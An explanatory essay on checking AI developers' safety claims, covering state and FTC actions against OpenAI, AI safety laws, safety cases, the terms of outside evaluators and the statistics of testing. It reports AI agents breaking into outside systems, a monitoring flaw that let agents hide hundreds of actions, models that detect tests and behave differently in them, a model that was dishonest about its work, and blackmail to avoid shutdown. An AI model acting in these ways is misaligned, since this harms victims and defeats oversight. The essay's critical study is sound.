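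Florida describes a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. It also cites a study in which people who consulted AI about their symptoms got the diagnosis wrong as often as people who didn't. These are serious allegations of harm from the product, but for the deception count, Florida has to connect them to a belief that OpenAI created.

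Florida tries to do so by pointing out that OpenAI's advertisements for farming, family businesses and health advice don't warn that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT itself displays such a warning. That may not be enough, because under FTC policy a company can break the law by attracting customers deceptively, even if they learn the truth later. But the FTC also considers how familiar the public is with a product, and many adults have heard that chatbots make things up. Florida's argument is stronger for children.

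Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases in which the company should have known better. The total depends on whether the court counts each advertisement or each person who saw it as a violation. The penalty for one advertisement would be trivial for OpenAI, but if 50,000 people saw it and the court counted each of them, the maximum would be $500 million.

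OpenAI replied that it had "put in place industry-leading protections and policies", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*. The company has also denied that its products are connected to the shooting at Florida State University and the other violence in the complaint.

On 28 September Florida asked the court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). According to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026), the request relied on that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, argued that OpenAI had admitted it couldn't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and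 place restrictions on OpenAI*).

### The October suits and the federal inquiry

Other states had been investigating OpenAI since at least June, when New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states. They wanted records on its advertising, its treatment of children and older people, and how it keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In August the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman about the attack on Hugging Face. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it controlled them, according to the Iowa Attorney General.

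On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Six of the eight had signed the August letter. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that each state sued in its own courts under its own consumer law, and that the attorneys general came from both parties. The states allege that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was suitable for young people while the chatbot encouraged emotional dependence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

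Eight US states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while undermining safety for profit, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Florida had made the same allegation in nearly the same words in June. The lawsuits are not eight independent findings, because states often copy each other's successful legal theories. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) had already described a Kentucky complaint as a template. Attorneys general are also politicians, and a lawsuit about children and a famous company brings them welcome publicity. The allegations may still be true, but a court will have to examine the evidence behind them.

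Some of that evidence may be out of date. In August OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and the incidents in the complaints may all have happened before then. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. The week before the suits, the advocacy group Common Sense Media said some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "no system is perfect" and that the company would keep improving safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), citing The Verge). This is a reasonable thing to say about the product, but it doesn't answer the charge about OpenAI's marketing, because a company can work hard on safety and still have overstated to parents what it had achieved.

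The states want civil penalties and orders to stop OpenAI from making misleading safety claims. OpenAI could obey such an order by improving ChatGPT, describing it more accurately or saying less about it. Arkansas has also asked its court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has additional safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. This request goes well beyond correcting misleading claims, so Arkansas will have to explain why a consumer law allows it.

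With California's suit of 16 November, at least ten states had sued OpenAI. These are allegations, and the states still have to prove them.

The FTC sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the eight states sued. A spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios, citing a person familiar with the inquiry, reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and some of the companies' marketing. The agency also planned to question senior executives and send demands to other organisations, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

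By asking for both incident records and marketing, the FTC could find out whether a company knew of evidence against a safety claim while advertising it. Outsiders can't see the records they would need to check this. Suppose Larkfield advertised on 1 June that its agents couldn't leave their test environment. If an engineer had reported an escape on 20 May, the FTC would want to know who read the report and who approved the advertisement. If the first escape happened on 10 June, the FTC would ask when Larkfield withdrew the claim.

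A regulator can open an inquiry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. When the FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September, it didn't say whether it had found any violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). By policy, the FTC keeps most requests for advertising evidence private, so the public may never see what the companies hand over unless the agency sues.

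### When investors can sue

American securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In most cases, an investor must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused a loss. An engineer's honest mistake in a safety report would not be enough.

The rules for selling new shares are stricter. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company knew it was false. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. It can only reduce what it pays by showing that some or all of the fall in the share price had other causes. Suppose Larkfield sells shares at $80 and they fall to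 $60 after investors learn that its prospectus misstated a safety test. If Larkfield shows that $12 of the fall came from a general slump in technology shares, an investor could recover the other $8 per share.

Warning investors about a risk protects a company less if the risk has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for warning of possible security problems without disclosing one it had already found. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could be sued for telling investors that its agents "might" break into other companies if it knew they already had.

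Securities law can apply to misleading safety claims. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the company said the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC charged that Boeing made the statement after an internal review had identified an ongoing safety problem. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charge. Although the claim sounded like puffery, the SEC could compare it with Boeing's own review.

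Most AI cases have been about abilities that companies made up. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. Such cases are fairly easy to prove because a regulator can check whether the software did what the company claimed. A claim that a model is unlikely to help terrorists is harder to prove false, because it is about probabilities and even the developer may not know whether it is true. The developer's investors may also have lost nothing yet, which would leave them little to sue for.

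In a few cases, a claim about what a product can do is also a claim about safety. In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating how reliably the scanners detected weapons, and Evolv settled. Because the scanners were safety devices, Evolv's claims about detection were also claims to parents about how safe their children were. Frontier developers make similar claims about filters and monitoring software, and a regulator could test those too.

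### Laws written for AI safety claims

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

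"Catastrophic" here covers only risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of several listed ways, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Challenges to false claims about teenagers' mental health or medical advice would usually have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

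The good-faith exception would protect many statements that give the wrong impression. For example, OpenAI's sentence about GPT-5.6 and attacks on hardened targets accurately described its tests. To argue that it violated SB 53, the attorney general would have to claim that readers took it as a statement about catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI acted unreasonably or in bad faith by publishing it.

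California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which began as promises that companies could break without legal consequences. This could matter to the state's dispute with OpenAI, which the state accuses of failing to follow its own safety practices. If those practices are in OpenAI's published framework, the company could be penalized for breaking them even if no statement misled anyone. A developer can still reduce its legal risk by writing a weaker framework.

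SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal without causing any of these harms, so the four-week delay in telling the victim probably wouldn't have broken this rule.

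New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois requires audits, which could address a weakness in the other two laws. A regulator can read what the developer promised in its framework, but needs someone inside the company to check whether the developer kept those promises.

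The European Union relies more on inspection. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving officials incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion would risk a fine of $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. These fines help protect regulators from misleading answers, but the public may not see those answers.

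### Whether liability discourages disclosure

Lyon and Maxwell's theory of greenwashing predicts that companies with good reputations may publish less if they face punishment for half-truths. There is some reason to worry that AI developers could respond the same way on safety. Pieces got into trouble over a precise number, and Florida used incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to argue that the company was out of control. A lawyer who follows these cases might advise a developer to publish fewer figures and investigate fewer incidents.

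Compulsory reporting is an obvious remedy, because a company can't avoid liability by staying silent when the law requires it to disclose. Prospectuses show that this can work. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors, and omitting an important one, such as its models' awareness of tests, could have exposed it to lawsuits. The example is imperfect evidence, since Anthropic also publishes unflattering findings elsewhere and might have disclosed these risks anyway.

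Mandatory reporting helps less if the company chooses what to report. Suppose a law requires Larkfield to publish "a summary of its safety tests", and Larkfield fails three of the 20 tests it runs. It could describe the tests too vaguely for anyone to learn about the failures, and its lawyers would probably prefer that to publishing 20 precise results that someone could later challenge. If the law named the 20 tests and required a score for each, leaving out the three failures would be an obvious violation.

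If a regulator names specific safety tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and the list would soon be out of date. The regulator would have to revise it often and require companies to report serious problems that the listed tests missed.

Protection for honest mistakes would also help. Under SB 53's good-faith exception, Larkfield could correct its 95% detection rate without much fear of a penalty, unless it had kept advertising the figure after finding the bug. A court could use dated records to check whether it had, so the law should require developers to keep them.

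## How to check a safety claim

Most people who read a safety claim can't demand the developer's test logs and emails. They can still learn a lot by asking five questions, in this order:

1. What exactly does the developer claim, about which model and in which setting?
2. What result would have refuted the claim?
3. Who ran the test, with what access, and who could block publication?
4. Does the test resemble real use?
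5. What happens if the claim proves false?

The order saves work, because if no result could have refuted a claim, it hardly matters who ran the test.

### Turning a slogan into a claim

Suppose Larkfield announces that its new model "resists misuse by hackers". A customer can't tell from this whether Larkfield tested the version now on sale, whether its filters were on, or whether testers tried one request or fifty. Larkfield could instead claim that version 4.2, with the filters in Larkfield's own app, gave working attack code in fewer than 1 in 200 conversations with professional testers who had an hour each. A customer who uses version 4.3, or who reaches the model without the filters, would then know to ask for other evidence.

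Before the test, Larkfield should also decide what result would change its mind about releasing the model. If it would have released the model whether the testers succeeded in 1 conversation in 200 or 1 in 20, the test did not affect the decision. If the evidence is a benchmark score, readers should also check whether the score simply rises with capability.

A test that a model has already failed is more convincing than one that every model passes. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, so these tests can produce results that the developer doesn't want. A later model's pass will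 therefore be stronger evidence, unless OpenAI trains that model specifically to pass them.

### Safety cases

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. A list of test scores lacks an argument for why the scores show that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case method to safety-critical industries.

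Suppose Larkfield sells a clinic an agent that emails test results to patients. Larkfield claims that in this clinic, no more than 1 email in 100,000 will go to the wrong person. It argues that an email goes to the wrong person only if the agent picks the wrong address and a separate checking program misses the mistake. If the agent picks the wrong address at most once in 1,000 emails and the checker misses at most 1 in 100 of those mistakes, the combined rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

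| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a wrong address at most once in 1,000 emails | 4 mistakes in a trial on 10,000 of the clinic's past emails | The clinic takes on many patients with similar names |
| The checker misses at most 1 in 100 of the agent's mistakes | It missed 3 of 1,000 emails that testers misaddressed on purpose | The agent's own mistakes are harder to spot than the testers' |
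| Every email goes through the checker | Larkfield's engineers inspected the code and the mail server's logs | An update gives the agent another way to send email |

From the scores alone, the clinic would know that the agent was right 99.96% of the time and that the checker caught 99.7% of planted errors. It might not notice that the argument depends on the two programs failing for different reasons. If both read addresses from the same out-of-date patient record, the checker will approve every wrong address that the record contains, and the true error rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. A critic who sees the safety case can point to that assumption as the step that fails.

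OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The documentation would ideally be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The paper concedes that AI may not allow the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

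Applying safety cases to training is an important change. A safety case written only for launch would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because that model was never meant for release.

The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the documentation has to cover alignment training, the isolation of the model, and live monitoring. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, which the people running the training must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to check the argument.

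The dissent report is a good idea, because people who want a run to go ahead tend to collect evidence in its favour. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, whose executives reportedly put speed first when employees warned them about monitoring before the July attack. According to 卜, OpenAI promises to publish what it learns from serious incidents, but not the safety cases themselves. The public will mostly have to rely on the auditors. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully carrying them out would be a huge improvement.

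By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It would help to know whether these safety cases already meet the standard that OpenAI described as an aspiration seven weeks earlier, or whether OpenAI began using the term before meeting that standard.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

"Independently tested" can describe very different arrangements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

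Three arrangements from 2026 show how much the terms vary:

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
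| What the company may remove from publications | Sensitive information | Information in narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Whether evaluators may tell the public about removals | Not on their own | Yes | Yes |

The summer exercise at OpenAI found flaws in the company's monitoring system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything from the summary, and METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards.

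Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much more open. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

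The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. CNA says these are off limits to METR, while UA.News says Anthropic may redact them. The exception for architecture could matter a great deal, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to keep the design secret, but an evaluator who can't examine it may miss a cause of the risk.

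Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. It is setting up three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers should remember that Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

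It is too early to judge what the new access has achieved. In *Updates*, METR lists reviews of two sections of that risk report, one on misalignment published on 20 October and one on automated research published on 5 November, but doesn't credit either to the team working inside Anthropic. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's reports without such a team. In March, for instance, METR (2026) used an unredacted copy to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That kind of review checks an argument the developer has chosen to make. An evaluator inside the company may also find problems that the developer left out or never noticed.

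OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its set of agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it is least able to prepare in advance, though some check is sensible because an employee may be mistaken.

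The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anyone can judge an evaluation by checking it against that list.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for this work, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A developer could therefore punish a harsh evaluator by choosing another one next time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. If the companies with the most to hide withdraw, the industry can look safer than it is. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for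 approval.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents. John Strand, who runs another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both could be right, because METR's staff may find serious problems in what they have time to examine, while the rest of the company's work will go unchecked. A report should therefore say what they didn't get to.

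### What a clean test can show

Suppose Larkfield runs an agent 1,000 times and sees no failures. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives 1,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

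This is a 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a clean test of 1,000 runs can't establish that. The same method works for any large number of clean runs:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failures per run | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a million runs a day |
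|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A rate of 3,000 failures a day would be acceptable if the failures were badly formatted tables, but catastrophic if they were break-ins.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Larkfield might instead have used ten different tasks and run each 100 times. If the agent nearly always does the same thing on the same task, Larkfield has little more than ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

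It also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, and running more tests doesn't correct an unrepresentative sample. If 1% of customers' tasks take the agent more than a day, and it fails in 10% of those and never in shorter ones, then a million tasks a day would include 10,000 long tasks and lead to 1,000 failures. If Larkfield tested only short tasks, it could complete ten million runs without a failure and calculate that customers should see no more than one failure every three days.

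OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built for long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that were "not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations", according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the failures, which are a reason to ask how long the test runs lasted whenever a developer reports a clean result for an agent.

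The bound doesn't help against attackers, who don't choose their requests at random. If one wording in a million gets past a filter, ordinary customers will rarely use it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and share it. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes an automated method for finding strings of text that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Some of these strings work on several models.

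Unrealistic tests can exaggerate danger too. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models would blackmail a fictional user to avoid being shut down, and the story reached Congress. But Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the models' other options. The UK's AI Security Institute criticized many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The blackmail test is good evidence that models can blackmail someone, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how often they would.

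### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test, can make the results unrepresentative even when the tasks are realistic.

Suppose Larkfield's agent recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 of its 1,000 clean runs show how it would behave with a customer. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or up to 30,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. The evidence is probably even weaker than this, because tests that strongly tempt the agent to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise. If it recognises every test, the clean result is no evidence of how it behaves with customers.

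Developers admit that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to it. Anthropic told investors that this problem significantly limits the company's ability to assess safety. OpenAI's September guidelines call for tracking it, according to 卜. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. A machine-written summary by Pulse Augur lists the problem among METR's concerns about Anthropic's sabotage report, though METR judged the risk to be low.

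These admissions show that the problem exists, but a reader of a system card needs to know how large it is for that model and test. Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test gives only a minimum for how often it does, since it may recognise a test without saying so. A developer can learn more by giving the model the same tasks in an obviously artificial version and a disguised one. If Larkfield's agent fails in none of 1,000 artificial runs and 8 of 1,000 disguised ones, chance is an unlikely explanation, because all eight failures would fall in the disguised group only about once in 256 experiments if the disguise made no difference.

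Models can also mistake the real world for a test. During Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests, Mythos 5 decided that a real target was part of a simulation. A model that behaves well in realistic tests could therefore still do harm if it thinks it is in an exercise where attacks are allowed.

### When testing becomes reassurance

Spelda and Stritecky argue more broadly that testing can't provide the guarantees people want from it, and that companies compensate with practices that make their products look safe.

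Each yes-or-no decision in an ordinary program can double the number of routes through it, so 30 decisions can produce more than a billion routes, too many to test. An engineer who calculates reliability from the tested routes has to make assumptions about errors in the others. A language model accepts almost any text, so its developer has to make even stronger assumptions about untested requests.

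Red-teaming has the same problem, because it has no fixed definition and depends on who takes part and what they look for. Spelda and Stritecky, drawing on earlier research, warn that it can become "security theater", a performance companies put on when people worry about AI. They think alignment training and red-teaming together changed the public image of AI safety enough for the Biden administration to include red-teaming in its executive order on AI.

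Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure whether red-teaming reassured anyone or whether officials would otherwise have demanded something better. It also proves less than it may seem to, since a test can be useful without guaranteeing anything. Testing is theatre when no result would have changed what the company did, but OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and METR and Redwood's work led to repairs.

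One proposed remedy is to use small models built for a single job. For example, a LinkedIn model that matches candidates to vacancies has a much narrower range of tasks to test than a general chatbot. Such a model can't replace a general one for every purpose, but a developer could make a far more specific safety claim about it.

An evaluator's reputation can also reassure people when the evaluator hasn't tested the model. In 2024 AI Lab Watch complained that many people in AI safety believed METR had ongoing access to leading companies' unreleased models. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. METR has much more access now, but each evaluation covers only certain models and questions. If a developer names METR in an announcement, readers should look for METR's own report on that model.

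### What follows if the claim is false

A safety claim is more credible if the developer would lose something by being wrong. The loss could be a fine, a lawsuit, a cancelled contract or an automatic halt. 卜 says OpenAI's guidelines require an automatic halt when nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

The details of such rules matter. OpenAI's staff responded to the alert of 27 June but let the test continue, so a rule that stops training only when people ignore an alert would have made no difference. OpenAI's guidelines also include a plan to pause every affected run when someone finds a flaw that may invalidate the safety case. That plan would have been more useful, but only if someone had recognised the flaw.

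Readers can check which document contains a promise to see whether breaking it could have legal consequences. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. It said that its older Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI dropped one of those practices, it might face criticism but no penalty.

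### Two sentences from one announcement

OpenAI's post of 18 November contains a good example of each kind of claim. OpenAI says that new requirements, such as safety cases, slow releases but give the company "greater confidence to safely move forward". It also says that it now monitors frontier models in most settings, including "all internal deployments that use tools".

| | "Greater confidence to safely move forward" | Monitors "all internal deployments that use tools" |
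|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | OpenAI feels more confident than before, about no particular model or harm | Whenever OpenAI's staff use a frontier model with tools, a monitoring system covers it |
| What would refute it? | Almost nothing that an outsider could find | One such deployment without monitoring |
| Who has tested it? | Nobody could test it as written | METR and Redwood tested the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, but not whether it covers everything now |
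| Does the test resemble real use? | There is no test | The claim is about real use, so OpenAI's own records could settle it |
| What if it is false? | Probably nothing, since it is close to puffery | A regulator could treat it as a false factual claim |

OpenAI also says that it paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports the part of its vague sentence about slower releases. But those facts don't show that the models it did release are safe. OpenAI could have given details that someone could check, such as how many training runs a reviewer had vetoed since September and why.

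The specific sentence is much better, but a reader could easily read too much into it. OpenAI claims to monitor these deployments, but doesn't claim that the monitoring catches everything. METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the system, so in July OpenAI could have monitored every one of these deployments and still missed many of the agents' actions. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws in the safeguards it uses. The word "most" also means that some other settings have no monitoring, and OpenAI doesn't list them in that sentence.

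An auditor could check the claim by comparing the monitoring records with a list of every internal deployment that uses tools, and by interviewing staff in case the list was incomplete. To test whether the monitoring works, the auditor could plant harmless imitations of misbehaviour and count how many raised an alert. Both checks would fit within the broader assessment of monitoring that OpenAI and METR have yet to settle.
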